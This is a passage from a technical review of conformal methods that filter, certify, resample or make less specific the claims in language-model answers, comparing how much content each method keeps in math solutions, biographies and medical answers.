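The paper's headline gain of 141% comes from the last row, where the learned score narrowly missed its target and still kept fewer than two claims per problem. The gain at 90% matters more in practice. On FELM, a benchmark that includes word problems, science and general knowledge, the share of claims kept rose from 41.5% to 46.3% at a 95% target but fell from 61.3% to 52.7% at 92%.

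One MATH solution shows where the gain comes from. It uses Vieta's formulas, which give the sum of an equation's roots without solving it. All 12 claims were correct, but GPT-5-mini rarely used this method when it answered again, so key steps had a resampling score of zero and filtering with the ordinary score removed every claim. Filtering with the learned score kept nine, largely because they were well connected in the graph and came late in the solution. A wrong argument can be just as well connected as a right one, so the same preference could favor false claims. Hittesdorf and colleagues warn that the learned weights may not carry over to such answers.

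The comparison with other learned scores supports training through the graph. A standard classifier trained on the same features to tell true claims from false ones kept almost no claims at strict targets. A score trained for claim-by-claim filtering kept fewer claims than plain resampling without the graph.

Hittesdorf and colleagues chose the training settings separately for each error level, so part of the gain may come from tuning. They also split the data into three parts, for training, deciding when to stop training, and testing, but don't mention a part reserved for setting the final threshold. If there was none, the error-free rates are measured results without a guarantee.

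### Certifying the opening of an argument

*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan et al., 2026) introduces CROP, a method that works without a dependency graph. CROP keeps every step of a solution before the first one whose score is too low, and passes the rest on for review or repair. The score threshold is calibrated on solutions in which someone has marked the errors, so that the kept steps contain a marked error with probability at most α. Keeping more steps can add an error but never remove one, so the probability of an error is monotone in the number of steps kept, and ordinary conformal calibration works.

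CROP in effect uses a graph in which every step depends on all earlier ones, so it can discard good steps unnecessarily. If a solution has two independent halves and the scorer flags a line in the first, CROP discards the second half too. Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried a similar straight-line graph. On MATH, it kept fewer claims than the model-generated graphs at most error levels. It did better on FELM, probably because those solutions are closer to a single chain of steps.

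Cheung and colleagues tested CROP at a 5% error level on a Llama model's solutions to arithmetic exercises and to school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. CROP kept 97.2% of the steps in arithmetic and 81.6% in GSM8K, while a method that accepts or rejects whole solutions at the same error level kept 95.8% and 77.9%. These figures are high largely because only 14% of the solutions contained any error. On PRMBench, where 96% of solutions contain an error, CROP kept 22% of the steps.

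A low score on a correct first step removes the entire solution, while a low score on a correct last step removes only that step. On GSM8K, the score that was best at ranking wrong steps below right ones therefore did not keep the most text. Solution length also affects the error rate. With one threshold for each type of problem, solutions of two to nine steps stayed below the 5% limit, but those with ten or more steps had an error rate of 9.7%. Ten steps is short for current reasoning models, so an operator working with longer solutions would need to calibrate on them.

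The certified opening is meant as a starting point for another attempt. Four models completed solutions from these openings. In five of the eight combinations of model and problem type, they got more final answers right than with the best alternative input, by 1 to 5.5 points. In the other three, they did about 1 point worse. When CROP stopped at or before the first error in a faulty solution, accuracy was about 20 points higher than when the model saw the full solution. When the opening included an error, accuracy was 20 points lower than when the model saw only the question.

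### Sampling a new answer instead of cutting the old one

Emmenegger and colleagues sample several complete answers instead of editing one. A second model estimates the probability that each claim in an answer is correct, assuming that all earlier claims are. The answer's score is the product of these estimates, so one doubtful claim lowers the score of the whole answer. The system discards answers that score below the threshold τ, then picks at random from the remaining answers and a refusal, which is always an option.

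In their experiments, the refusal had a weight of 0.1 and twenty sampled answers shared the other 0.9. Suppose that seven of the twenty contain an error:

| Answers that pass | Of these, faulty | Chance of a refusal | Chance of a faulty answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 10% | 31.5% |
| 8 | 2 | 22% | 20% |
| 2 | 0 | 53% | 0% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

In the second row, each passing answer has a weight of 0.045, so the total is 8 × 0.045 + 0.1 = 0.46, of which the two faulty answers contribute 0.09. Calibration averages the last column over the calibration questions and picks the lowest threshold that keeps the average within α, after the usual allowance for the unseen question. The chance in that column can rise with the threshold, as the false share of a filtered answer can, so the method uses each question's highest value at that threshold or any stricter one.

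This method needs no dependency graph, because the user receives a whole solution. The labeller marks each step as correct if it follows from the steps before it, and if every step passes, the whole argument is sound. The drawback is that all twenty answers to every calibration question need labels. Emmenegger and colleagues had GPT-5.4 do this for 500 MATH problems and 682 biographies written by Llama-3.3-70B.

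The sampler and a version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, built for comparison, both met their targets. On MATH, the filter often left solutions without a correct final answer once the target reached 60%. The sampler lost fewer correct final answers, and among the questions it did not refuse, the share with a complete and correct solution rose as the target became stricter. On biographies, GPT-5.4 rated the sampler's answers more complete and more helpful than filtered ones, but it preferred the filter when refusals were counted, since a shortened biography is worth more than none. Sampling therefore suits tasks where a partial answer has little value.

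The sampler only helps if the model can solve the problem. If none of the twenty solutions is right, the sampler refuses when the score works well and returns a wrong answer when it doesn't. The exact guarantee also requires choosing among a fixed number of sampled answers. A system that keeps sampling until something passes has the guarantee only in the limit, as the number of calibration answers per question grows. Emmenegger and colleagues simulated such a system with a cap of 50 attempts and counted every question that reached the cap as an error. Refusal weights well below 0.1 then broke the guarantee at strict targets.

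### If the graph is wrong

An extra arrow in the graph can make the filter delete a claim that didn't need its supposed support, which removes text but adds no errors. A missing arrow can again let the filter keep a claim after deleting its support. If GPT-4o omits the arrow from step 2 to step 3 in the therapy problem, for example, the filter can delete the cost of a session and keep the total.

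Rubin-Toles and colleagues prove that the lower limit, at least 1 − α, holds whatever the quality of the graph, though the upper limit requires a valid graph. But the proof assumes that the labeller judges each filtered answer directly. A less laborious method labels each claim once, as correct or incorrect, assuming its supports in the graph are correct. It then treats a filtered answer as sound if all its claims were labelled correct and none has lost a support. With the arrow missing from the graph, this check approves the therapy answer even though a supporting claim is missing. Calibration and any later test that uses the same labels then count the answer as a success. If γ is the probability that a filtered answer passes the check but a careful reader would reject it, the guarantee falls from 1 − α to 1 − α − γ.

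There is little evidence on γ. Rubin-Toles and colleagues checked ten of GPT-4o's graphs by hand and found them all valid, but up to 26% of its graphs could still be invalid (at 95% confidence). More reassuringly, when they calibrated on the lower-effort labels and tested against human judgements of whole filtered answers, the results stayed within both limits on MATH. However, GPT-4o struggled with longer solutions, and only four of ten graphs by Llama-3.1-70B were valid. The Llama experiment used the lower-effort labels for both calibration and testing, so its results could not have revealed a missing arrow.

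Valid graphs do not always keep the most text. On ten problems, GPT-4o's graphs kept more claims than ideal graphs that people drew. GPT-4o often linked one wrong step to another, which an ideal graph need not do, and these links gave the later mistakes low effective scores.

An operator who doubts the graphs can instead use the straight line, which treats each claim as depending on every earlier one. It cannot omit a dependency as long as the solution never uses a result before stating it. Another option is to keep the graphs and have a person label the filtered answers directly. The person starts with the version that survives the strictest threshold and reads longer versions as the threshold falls, stopping at the first one with a false or unsupported step. The conformity score is the effective score of the claims whose addition caused the failure. An answer with eight claims has at most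 eight non-empty versions, and each usually adds only a line or two to the last, so the labeling takes less work than it seems. With these labels, a bad graph can cause text to be removed unnecessarily but cannot weaken the guarantee. However, the labels apply only to one scoring rule and one set of graphs, so changing either means reading the answers again.

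## Making a doubtful claim less specific instead of deleting it

Deleting a doubtful claim also removes the part of it that was reliable. If a model gives 14 March 1932 as a politician's date of birth and the filter deletes the claim, the reader loses the decade along with the day, although the model may have been wrong only about the day. The alternative is to replace the claim with a less specific one. For a birth date, the versions form a chain:

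14 March 1932 → 1932 → the 1930s → the 20th century → nothing.

Each less specific version of a claim follows from the version before it, so if one version is correct, all the later ones are too. The probability of being correct therefore never decreases as the claim becomes less specific, and it reaches 100% when nothing is claimed. Deletion is the same procedure with only two versions, the original claim (such as an exact date) and no claim.

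### Setting the threshold over a chain

Each version gets its own score, for instance the share of resampled answers that agree with it. Answers that disagree about the day often agree about the year. The system gives the most specific version that scores above τ. Suppose that the politician's true date of birth is 2 May 1931:

| Version | Score | Correct? | Given when τ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 1932 | 0.40 | no | below 0.40 |
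| 1932 | 0.65 | no | from 0.40 to just under 0.65 |
| the 1930s | 0.90 | yes | from 0.65 to just under 0.90 |
| the 20th century | 0.98 | yes | from 0.90 to just under 0.98 |
| nothing | none | counts as correct | 0.98 or higher |

The conformity score is the lowest threshold at which the output is correct, which here is 0.65. If an answer has several claims, its score is the highest of the claims' scores. Calibration then works the same way as it does for deletion.

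With deletion, the conformity score of this claim would be only 0.40. Given the same scores, using a chain never gives a lower conformity score than deletion, because the vaguer versions can be false too. So τ is at least as high with chains, and the filter keeps no more exact claims than deletion does. But it also keeps vaguer versions of claims that deletion would remove entirely.

Models don't always write valid chains. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) had five models write chains for the claims in their long answers and checked 582 steps from 150 chains by hand. Of these, 560 (96.2%) were less specific than the step before and followed from it. Another 15 changed a different part of the claim, and 7 did not follow from the step before. The 22 faulty steps could affect up to 15% of the chains.

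Suppose the true date is 14 March 1932, but the model's third version is "the late 1930s". The output is correct at the lowest threshold, which keeps the exact date, but false at any τ from 0.65 to just under 0.90. Mohri and Hashimoto handle this case with the condition they also use for partial factuality: the conformity score is the lowest threshold at which the output is correct and stays correct at every higher threshold, which is 0.90 here. With this condition, the guarantee holds however badly the model writes the chain, as long as the last link is empty. Faulty steps raise τ, which removes more text from the output.

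Goren and colleagues' calibration rule omits the condition and uses the lowest threshold at which the output is correct. It also treats every claim as a separate calibration case, although claims in the same answer tend to be wrong together. On LongFact, a benchmark of open-ended questions, each calibration set had roughly 1,400 claims from about 23 answers, which is much weaker evidence than 1,400 independent claims would be. The measured error rates were still close to their targets on average.

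### Conformal Linguistic Calibration

Dates have obvious coarser versions, but most facts don't. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, derive the vaguer versions from the different answers that a model gives to the same question:

1. Sample 100 answers from the model, in their case Meta's Llama-3-8B.
2. Have a language model list the distinct answers, and count how many samples match each one.
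3. Start a set with the most frequent answer and add the others in order of similarity to it. For the year of Brexit, if the top answer is 2020, then 2019 joins the set before 2016, even if 2016 is more frequent.
4. Stop at several sizes, from sets that cover 20 of the samples to one that covers all 100. For each set, have GPT-4o write a claim that fits the answers inside it and none of those outside.
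5. Choose the size by calibration.

Step 3 relies on similarity because unrelated answers have nothing in common for a claim to describe. The prompt for step 4 presents the answers as the beliefs of someone who is unsure. Without this framing, GPT-4o often ignored the false answers in the set. In the prompt's example, a person thinks the best football player of all time is Pelé, Maradona or Messi, but not Ronaldo, Zidane or Cruyff. The resulting claim is that the best player comes from South America.

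The claims fit their sets fairly well. On about 50 questions, a reader who saw a claim and the list of sampled answers picked out 91% of the answers in the claim's set, and 81% of the reader's picks belonged to it.

A vague claim can be true even when the set does not contain the right answer. The model's most frequent answer for Pepi Litman's birthplace was Kiev, which is wrong. The next, less specific version, "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", is also wrong. Dropping the region gives "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine", which is correct.

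Learn-Then-Test calibrates λ, the number of samples that the set must cover. For a given λ, it calculates how likely the calibration results would be if the error rate were above the limit, and accepts λ only if they would be very unlikely. This guarantees that, with high probability over calibration sets, all accepted values have error rates within the limit. Like Kotte's method for whole answers, Learn-Then-Test does not need a monotone loss, which matters because GPT-4o's vaguer claims do not always follow from its more specific ones.

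This chain also never reaches an empty claim. Even at λ = 100 the system still claims something, which can be false if none of the 100 samples was close to the truth, so there may be no λ that meets a strict target.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen because GPT-4 found them hard, and on Natural Questions, which come from Google searches. Factuality rose steadily with λ and stayed within the guaranteed region. But even the vaguest claims fell well short of the 80% or 90% that operators usually set for a deletion filter. The plots' factuality axes run from about 10% to 50% for SimpleQA and from 30% to 70% for Natural Questions.

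On SimpleQA, the rewritten claims were much more factual than the answers of a system that abstained when its top answer was infrequent. They were also more factual than the answers of GPT-4o, which gets 38.2% of the questions right, but that comparison favors the small model because its claims were vaguer than GPT-4o's exact answers.

The full procedure takes a lot of computation, so Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to rewrite claims in one step. They used 2,042 rewriting examples from SimpleQA and 1,728 from Natural Questions, each with an instruction such as to make the claim vague enough that one would be "somewhat confident" in it. On claims from biographies, the trained model's rewrites were correct more often than the original claims, and their accuracy rose with the requested confidence. Llama without this training did not follow the requested levels consistently. The trained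 model's rewrites have no guarantee, because the calibration covered a different procedure and different questions. An operator could restore the guarantee by treating the model's versions of a claim as a chain and calibrating on labelled biographies.

### Measuring specificity

For dates, the calendar provides a measure. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, assume that the reader already knows the date to within 1,000 years. If an answer narrows it to a period of w years, the share of the possible information that it gives is

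log(1000 / w) / log(1000 × 365).

An exact date scores 1 for information, the month and year 0.73, the year alone 0.54, the decade 0.36 and the century 0.18. Replacing a date with its year therefore loses a little under half of the information, while deleting the date loses all of it.

Goren and colleagues extend the idea to other claims by counting how many things fit the description. The database Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London, so "born in London" scores

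1 − log(20,313) / log(12,352,844) = 0.39.

"Born in England" fits 135,340 people and scores 0.28, while "is a person" scores 0. Errors or gaps in the database make the counts less accurate. On 100 claims, the scores differed by 0.11 on average from those based on a human annotator's estimates.

Other measures don't use counts. Jiang and colleagues use the negative logarithm of a claim's probability given the question, as estimated by a trained model, so a claim that is easy to guess scores low. They replace personal names with "PersonX" so that the model can't use what it has learned about the person. The average score fell smoothly as λ rose. When they only prompted Llama to rewrite claims to a given confidence, the rewrites quickly lost most of their information.

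In *Granuscore*, Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer that rates how vague any sentence is, with 100 being the vaguest. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29. Replacing San Diego with California raises the score to 40, and replacing it with the United States raises it to 55. The scorer identified the vaguer of two answers to the same question 89% of the time, while counting words did hardly better than chance (52%). But the score measures only how general the wording is, so a false claim can score as highly specific.

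### True statements that carry no information

A vague enough statement meets any factuality target. "Somebody wrote it" counts as a correct answer to who wrote *The Great Gatsby* under Jiang and colleagues' grading instructions. They argue that their method avoids such answers because its factuality stays close to the guaranteed minimum, but that shows only that the guarantee is tight. Better evidence is that factuality on SimpleQA stayed near or below 50% even with this lenient grading, which would have been impossible if most claims had been that vague.

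The trained rewriter produced some empty claims. At the "confident" level, it turned a claim that the cricketer Carl Rackemann played 10 One-Day Internationals into a claim that the number he played is a positive integer. It replaced a claim about Tim Whitnall's date of birth with a statement that no information was available, which does not follow from the original claim and is false if anyone has recorded the date.

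Uninformative statements also inflate the usual measures of a filter's usefulness. If a system replaced every deleted claim with such a statement, retention and the non-empty rate would both be 100%. An operator who uses vaguer claims should therefore also report a measure of how much information the output contains.

A simple safeguard is to end each chain with the last version worth reading, followed by an empty claim. For a birth date, the last version might be the decade. The empty claim preserves the guarantee. Goren and colleagues build this into their prompts, which tell the model to stop when another step would be trivial and to leave low-information statements out of the final text.

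*Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) objects that editing an answer to meet a factuality target can leave it "overly vague", and returns a set of answers instead. When a question has two likely answers, a set such as "New York or Los Angeles" is clearly more useful than "a coastal city". When there are many similar candidates, a general term is easier to read. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) replaces groups of similar image labels with a higher-level concept while preserving the coverage guarantee.

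### What rewriting adds to deletion

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, compared the two approaches on GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 LongFact questions. Their system keeps each claim, replaces it with one vaguer version or deletes it, with separate score thresholds for exact and vaguer claims. The last column counts a supported vaguer claim as 0.6 of an exact one:

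| Method | Claims in the answers | Share supported | Supported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 11,705 | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| Deletion only | 10,823 | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| Vaguer version or deletion | 11,085 | 98.7% | 92.6% |

Deletion removed 882 claims. The totals imply that rewriting kept 262 of these in a vaguer form, about 245 of them supported, and deleted the other 620. The gain is small because GPT-5.4 made few unsupported claims. The unedited answers already met the requirement to keep unsupported claims below 10%, so the experiment does not test how rewriting performs under a stricter limit. Huang and colleagues also say their calibration does not give a full conformal guarantee, because they chose the thresholds on the same data they used to check the limit.

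Rewriting a doubtful claim to be less specific has a larger advantage over deleting it when the model makes more mistakes or the operator tolerates fewer. Goren and colleagues plotted the share of false claims against the share of information retained, for every possible threshold. A smaller area under this curve is better. Averaged over five models, the area was 21% smaller for rewriting than for deletion on biographies and 13% smaller on LongFact.

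Readers may still prefer the original answer if the model is accurate. In 100 blind comparisons, a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol judges preferred the rewritten answer 58 times and the original 21 times, with 21 ties. For answers by GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, the judges preferred the original 12 times and the rewrite 3 times, often because both were about equally correct and the original had more detail. The test did not compare rewriting with deletion.

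Rewriting takes longer than deletion because each doubtful claim needs a chain of versions, four or five on average, and a score for each one. The whole procedure increased the time per answer from 109 to 281 seconds with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 8.5 to 80 seconds with gpt-oss-20b. Part of the added time is spent splitting the answer into claims and scoring them, which deletion also requires. Calibration also takes more labelling, since someone must check the vaguer versions as well as the original.

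### Training a model to choose the level itself

Ellinger and Groh trained four models to answer at a suitable level of specificity without later editing. They sampled 20 answers to each question about when or where a well-known person was born or died, and used the most specific value that at least 16 of them supported as the training answer. If no value had that much support, the training answer was "I don't know".

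Ellinger and Groh compared the result with a fixed rule that shortens every date to the same level, such as the year. The rule raised the accuracy of Mistral's Ministral 3 3B on dates from 38% to 75%, so many of its wrong dates had the right year. To balance accuracy against detail, they gave a correct answer its information score, a wrong answer −1 and no answer 0. On dates, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B averaged 0.20 before training, 0.29 with the best fixed rule and 0.38 after training. Google's Gemma 4 31B did worse after training (0.16) than with the fixed rule (0.30).

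Like resampling scores, this method misses mistakes that a model always repeats. All 20 of Gemma's samples put the chemist Harold Urey's birth in 1898 instead of 1893, so the trained model gave 1898. These trained models have no conformal guarantee, but a calibrated chain would also give the wrong year unless τ was high enough to exclude even versions that all the samples agree on.

### Hedging words

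Adding "probably" to a claim expresses doubt but leaves the claim unchanged. In Ellinger and Groh's example, "probably March 10, 1879" for Albert Einstein's date of birth, the reader can't tell whether the doubt is about the day, the month or the year. Einstein was born on March 14, so the hedged date is wrong, while "1879" is correct and shows how precise the model can be.

Jiang and colleagues' grader accepts a vaguer claim if it is consistent with the reference, but rejects a wrong name even when the answer presents it as only a possibility. A labeller for a conformal filter needs the same rule. If "probably" made a false claim acceptable, the system could meet any factuality target by adding the word to every sentence.

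Hedging is still useful after the level of detail is set, because even a vaguer claim can be false. From "probably in 1879", a reader learns both how precise the answer is and that it may be wrong. The hedge needs calibration too, because a reader can't tell whether "probably" means 60% or 95%. Cherian and colleagues calibrate stated levels, such as 63%, but these apply to a whole answer, not to a single claim.

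## How much content survives in biographies and medical answers

Published filters that aim to leave no false claims in at least 90% of outputs keep between 1% and about 25% of the claims in biographies, and between 2% and 50% in medical answers. These figures vary partly because of the method, but also because of the model that wrote the answers, their length and the labels, so two retention figures for the same target can come from very different tasks.

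### Biographies

Mohri and Hashimoto filtered 50 biographies written by GPT-4, using the resampling score and an 80% target. The share of biographies without errors rose from about 25% to about 80%, and about half of the claims remained. Because they had only 50 biographies, they tested each one with a threshold set on the other 49.

Most biographies lost close to half of their claims, but some lost far more or less:

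| Person | Kept | Deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Zelma Wilson | American; architect | years of birth and death; sustainable design; early woman founder of a firm in California; solar energy; natural materials; two named buildings; work for women in architecture |
| Katsunosuke Hori | Japanese; actor and voice actor; work in anime and video games | date and place of birth; three named titles; the Japanese voice of Gandalf |
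| Jesse Foppert | American; former baseball pitcher; date and place of birth; the two teams he pitched for; injuries; later work as a coach | a top prospect in 2003 |

Wilson's entire filtered biography is one sentence of six words.

Cherian and colleagues ran a larger test on GPT-3.5-Turbo's biographies of 8,516 people, but they allowed up to three false claims in each, about a tenth of the roughly 27 claims in an average biography. They aimed to keep at least 80% of the claims and lowered the stated probability of meeting the three-claim limit as far as that required, which gave levels between roughly 60% and 90%. For comparison, they also filtered the biographies with a single threshold at a fixed level. They show those results only in a plot whose scale starts at 60% of claims kept, so the single threshold appears to have kept most of the text.

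Noh and colleagues drew 2,000 of the same biographies at random and allowed no false claims. They calibrated on 1,500, tested on 500 and repeated the experiment 30 times. They did the same with 2,000 of the medical answers that Cherian and colleagues had collected. The table shows the share of claims kept by a single threshold, by thresholds that depend on features of the question and answer, and by their own method, MACI, which multiplies claim probabilities and sets a threshold for each group:

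| Material | Target | Single threshold | Feature-dependent thresholds | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 80% | 2% | 19% | 43% |
| Biographies | 90% | 1% | 11% | 25% |
| Biographies | 95% | 1% | 6% | 13% |
| Medical answers | 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| Medical answers | 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| Medical answers | 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |

For biographies at the 90% target, MACI kept about seven claims per person and the feature-dependent thresholds kept about three. The single threshold kept roughly one claim for every four people, so most of its biographies must have been empty. In another experiment on the same biographies and target, MACI kept 28% of claims, so a gap of two or three percentage points between methods is weak evidence that one keeps more than the other.

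MACI removed a larger share of the claims about obscure people than about well-known ones. At the 80% target, it kept 51% of the claims about the people with the most Wikipedia page views, 46% for the middle group and 36% for those with the fewest. At the 90% target, the three groups were almost equal, at 24%, 24% and 21%.

Noh and colleagues also tried a method whose guarantee must hold within bands of the conformity score as well as within each group. It met its 90% target but kept only 1% to 3% of the claims in biographies, while MACI kept 23% to 28%.

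### Medical answers

Cherian and colleagues filtered GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to questions from four collections, including search-engine queries and medication questions. They required every remaining claim to be supported by the reference answer. In each of 100 random splits, they calibrated on 2,354 answers and tested on 500. At a 90% target, the filter kept 24% of the claims with the resampling score and 39% with a learned mixture of four scores. When they let the stated probability vary, most answers kept at least 70% of their claims.

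The medical answers in Noh and colleagues' sample contain about 17 claims each. At the 90% target, MACI therefore kept eight or nine claims per answer, the feature-dependent thresholds kept about five, and the single threshold kept about one claim for every three answers.

All three methods kept more of the medical answers than of the biographies at most targets, probably because the medical answers are shorter and had fewer errors before filtering. A fixed cut-off that deleted 3% of claims left 56% of the medical answers free of false claims, compared with 12% of the biographies.

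MACI kept 53% of the claims in answers about what a patient should do, 48% in answers giving information and 47% in answers interpreting symptoms. The differences were larger when Noh and colleagues grouped the answers by risk index, with MACI keeping 41% of the claims in high-risk answers and 52% in low-risk ones.

MACI's lead over earlier methods may be smaller than the table suggests. Noh and colleagues ran the feature-dependent thresholds with the resampling score, not with the learned mixture that kept 39% in the earlier study. Compared with that 39%, MACI's 50% is a lead of 11 points instead of the table's 19, and the two figures come from different samples of answers. *Conformal Policy Control* uses the same medical answers but doesn't help settle the question, because it limits the average share of false claims and measures the share of true claims kept instead of retention.

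### Why the single threshold keeps 2%, 24% or half

At face value, the three studies' results for the single-threshold method differ widely. It kept 24% of a medical answer in one study, 2% in another and half of a biography in the third.

The 24% figure is probably mislabelled. In their plot legend, Cherian and colleagues call this baseline "Conformal Factuality", their name for the single threshold. But they write that all of the displayed medical results used a feature-dependent threshold. If that is right, the 24% should be compared with the 31% that Noh and colleagues measured for feature-dependent thresholds, and the two studies roughly agree. The seven-point difference could come from the sample of answers, the calibration size or the scores.

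That leaves the 2%, which is low enough to be suspicious. At least 44% of the medical answers contained a false claim before filtering, because 56% were free of error even after a light filter. Suppose that each of these answers contained four false claims, and that a filter ignored the scores and kept a random 6% of all claims. The share of answers with a surviving false claim would be

0.44 × (1 − 0.94⁴) = 9.6%,

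which meets the 90% target. With eight false claims in each faulty answer, the random filter could still keep 3%. So the single threshold did no better than random deletion, and perhaps worse.

A score can perform this badly if the labeller rejected many of the highest-scoring claims, and the medical labels make that likely. One answer about how reactive arthritis differs from other arthritis lists joint stiffness and fatigue among the symptoms, and the labeller marked both claims as incorrect. Stiff joints are a standard symptom of arthritis, so the reference answer probably didn't mention them. A model that answers the question again will probably mention stiffness again, which gives the claim a top resampling score. If the calibration answers contain enough claims like this, the threshold rises until almost no claims pass.

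Thresholds that depend on features of the answer, such as its average resampling score, can avoid some of this loss. If answers with a high average contain fewer errors, the threshold can be lower for them and higher for the rest. Since roughly half of the answers had no false claims, much of the surviving 31% may come from answers that were kept nearly whole, while other users received almost nothing. Noh and colleagues report only the average, so this is a guess.

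For biographies, the results are harder to reconcile. Two studies used a single threshold, a resampling score and an 80% target, but one kept about 50% of the content and the other about 2%. A third study's result falls in between. Rubashevskii and colleagues used Google's Gemma-3 12B, a 2025 model, and calibrated one threshold on biographies and seven other kinds of question together.

| | Mohri and Hashimoto | Rubashevskii and colleagues | Noh and colleagues |
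|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | GPT-4 | Gemma-3 12B | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
| Biographies | 50 | 300 | 2,000 |
| Claims per answer | roughly 10 | about 27, over all eight kinds | 27 |
| Free of error before filtering | about 25% | not given | at most 12% |
| Score | resampling, ties broken by stated confidence | the model's own word probabilities | resampling, no tie-breaking described |
| Labels | by hand, using Google | by GPT-4o | by GPT-3.5-Turbo, from Wikipedia passages |
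| Share of claims kept | about 50% | 20% | 2% |

The number of claims per answer probably has a large effect on how much content survives. Suppose 1% of all claims are false but get the top score, independently of each other. Then 9.6% of biographies with 10 claims contain at least one such claim, and 23.8% of those with 27 do. At an 80% target, the threshold can stay below the top score for the short biographies but has to reach it for the long ones, where the filter then deletes nearly everything.

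The number of claims a percentage represents also depends on the length of the answer. Half of a 10-claim biography is five claims, while the 43% that MACI kept at the same target is about twelve. Part of that difference may come from how the text was split rather than how much it said, because a splitter that produces smaller claims gets more of them from the same paragraph.

Breaking ties with a second score should help too. The difference in labelling has the same effect, because Mohri and Hashimoto could search the web for each claim, while the automatic labeller saw only a few Wikipedia passages.

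The results for biographies with a target of up to three errors support this account. A single threshold seems to have kept more than 60% of the claims in these biographies, while others from the same collection kept 1% or 2%. With three errors allowed, a few confident mistakes or wrong labels do little harm.

The studies do not show how much each difference contributes, because none of them applied one study's method to another's answers. Some details of the scores are also unclear. Noh and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to generate the repeated answers for some of their tests, but they don't state whether they also did so for the single-threshold figures. Cherian and colleagues report resampling with the temperature, which controls how much repeated answers vary, set to 5. This may be a misprint, since Mohri and Hashimoto used 1 and OpenAI's interface accepts at most 2.

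An operator should therefore not expect any of these retention figures to carry over to another service. A pilot using a few hundred answers to questions from the service's own users, split into claims and scored as the service will do it, would be a better guide.

### Which claims survive

Filters based on resampling tend to keep what the model repeats each time, which is usually the best-known or most general part of an answer. In Hori's biography, filtering keeps the claim that he is a Japanese voice actor but removes the roles that a fan might want to look up. GPT-4 had written that the Venezuelan athlete Roxana Diaz specializes in the 400-meter hurdles. Filtering removes her event but keeps the claim that she is an athlete who has competed for Venezuela. Someone who asks about a person by name often already knows such general facts.

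The pattern has exceptions. Foppert's exact date of birth survived, and so did the years of birth and death of Zamfir Ralli-Arbore, a political activist from Bessarabia, although the filter deleted his party and the field of history he specialized in. A precise claim survives if the model repeats it consistently. Mohri and Hashimoto selected these examples, and none of the studies sorted the surviving claims by type.

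Retention figures also count trivial claims as content. The list from the arthritis answer has separate entries for the claims that reactive arthritis is a condition, a type of arthritis and a form of arthritis. These claims are unlikely to be wrong, and every repeated answer is likely to support them. If a filter keeps half of the list, including these claims, the patient gets much less than half of the useful information.

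MACI's scores favor general claims for a different reason, since the language model is prompted to give higher scores to claims that experts widely accept. Textbook facts about a drug should therefore survive more often than advice that depends on the patient's age or other medication, although the patient may need that advice more.

Filtering can still be worth the loss of several true claims if it removes a harmful false one. For example, one answer comparing the antidepressant amitriptyline with the anxiety drug alprazolam contains about twenty claims, two of which the labeller marked false. One of the two is that confusion is not a typical side effect. A patient who believed it might not report a symptom that a doctor should know about.

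But a list with gaps can also mislead, because readers tend to treat it as complete. If the filter removes stiffness and fatigue from the symptoms of reactive arthritis, someone who has both might conclude that the cause is something else. The guarantee doesn't cover this mistake, since every remaining symptom is correct. A medical service could reduce this risk by stating next to the answer how many claims it removed and what they were about, for example "two statements about symptoms", without repeating them.

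### Newer models

Results for recent models are scarce. Both medical studies use answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. For biographies, Rubashevskii and colleagues provide the most useful results, although their models are small. At the 80% target, a single threshold kept 20% of the claims in Gemma's biographies and 18% in Mistral 7B's. A threshold learned from the question's text kept 17% and 19%, so adapting the threshold didn't preserve more of the biographies.

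The main obstacle was the score, which separated false claims from correct ones poorly. On a measure of how well a score finds false claims, the best of six scores based on the models' own word probabilities reached 0.24 for Gemma's answers, where random guessing reached 0.14 and a perfect score would reach 1. As a result, the single threshold deleted 81% of Gemma's correct claims, averaged over all eight kinds of question, almost the same as the 83% of all claims it deleted. For Mistral, it deleted 82% of the correct claims.

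Labelling errors made the loss of content somewhat worse. When people checked 40 of GPT-4o's labels, most of the disagreements were over correct claims that GPT-4o had marked incorrect. Such errors raise the threshold, which removes more claims.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* studied systems that look up documents, and used gpt-5-nano to write biographies. Even with access to Wikipedia pages, its scorers kept few true claims at strict factuality targets.

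A stronger model should keep more of its content, because its answers contain fewer false claims to filter out. But if errors are independent, each claim in a 27-claim biography would have to be correct 99.6% of the time for 90% of biographies to be free of false claims without filtering. For medical answers with 17 claims, the figure is 99.4%. A model that got 98% of its claims right would write an error-free biography only 58% of the time, so an operator with a 90% target would still need a filter, with a score that can identify the one claim in fifty that is wrong.

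## How much content survives in open-domain questions

In a reply to a question such as "Where was Donovan Mitchell picked in the draft?", one claim answers the question and the rest is background, whereas most biographies have no single most important fact. A filter can therefore delete most of the reply without losing the answer, but the reply becomes useless if the filter deletes the claim that answers the question.

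Mohri and Hashimoto tested their filter on 50 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. About three quarters of GPT-4's answers contained no incorrect claim, and deleting about a quarter of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points. The filter deleted about half the claims in the biographies, but a much smaller share of the biographies were error-free before filtering.

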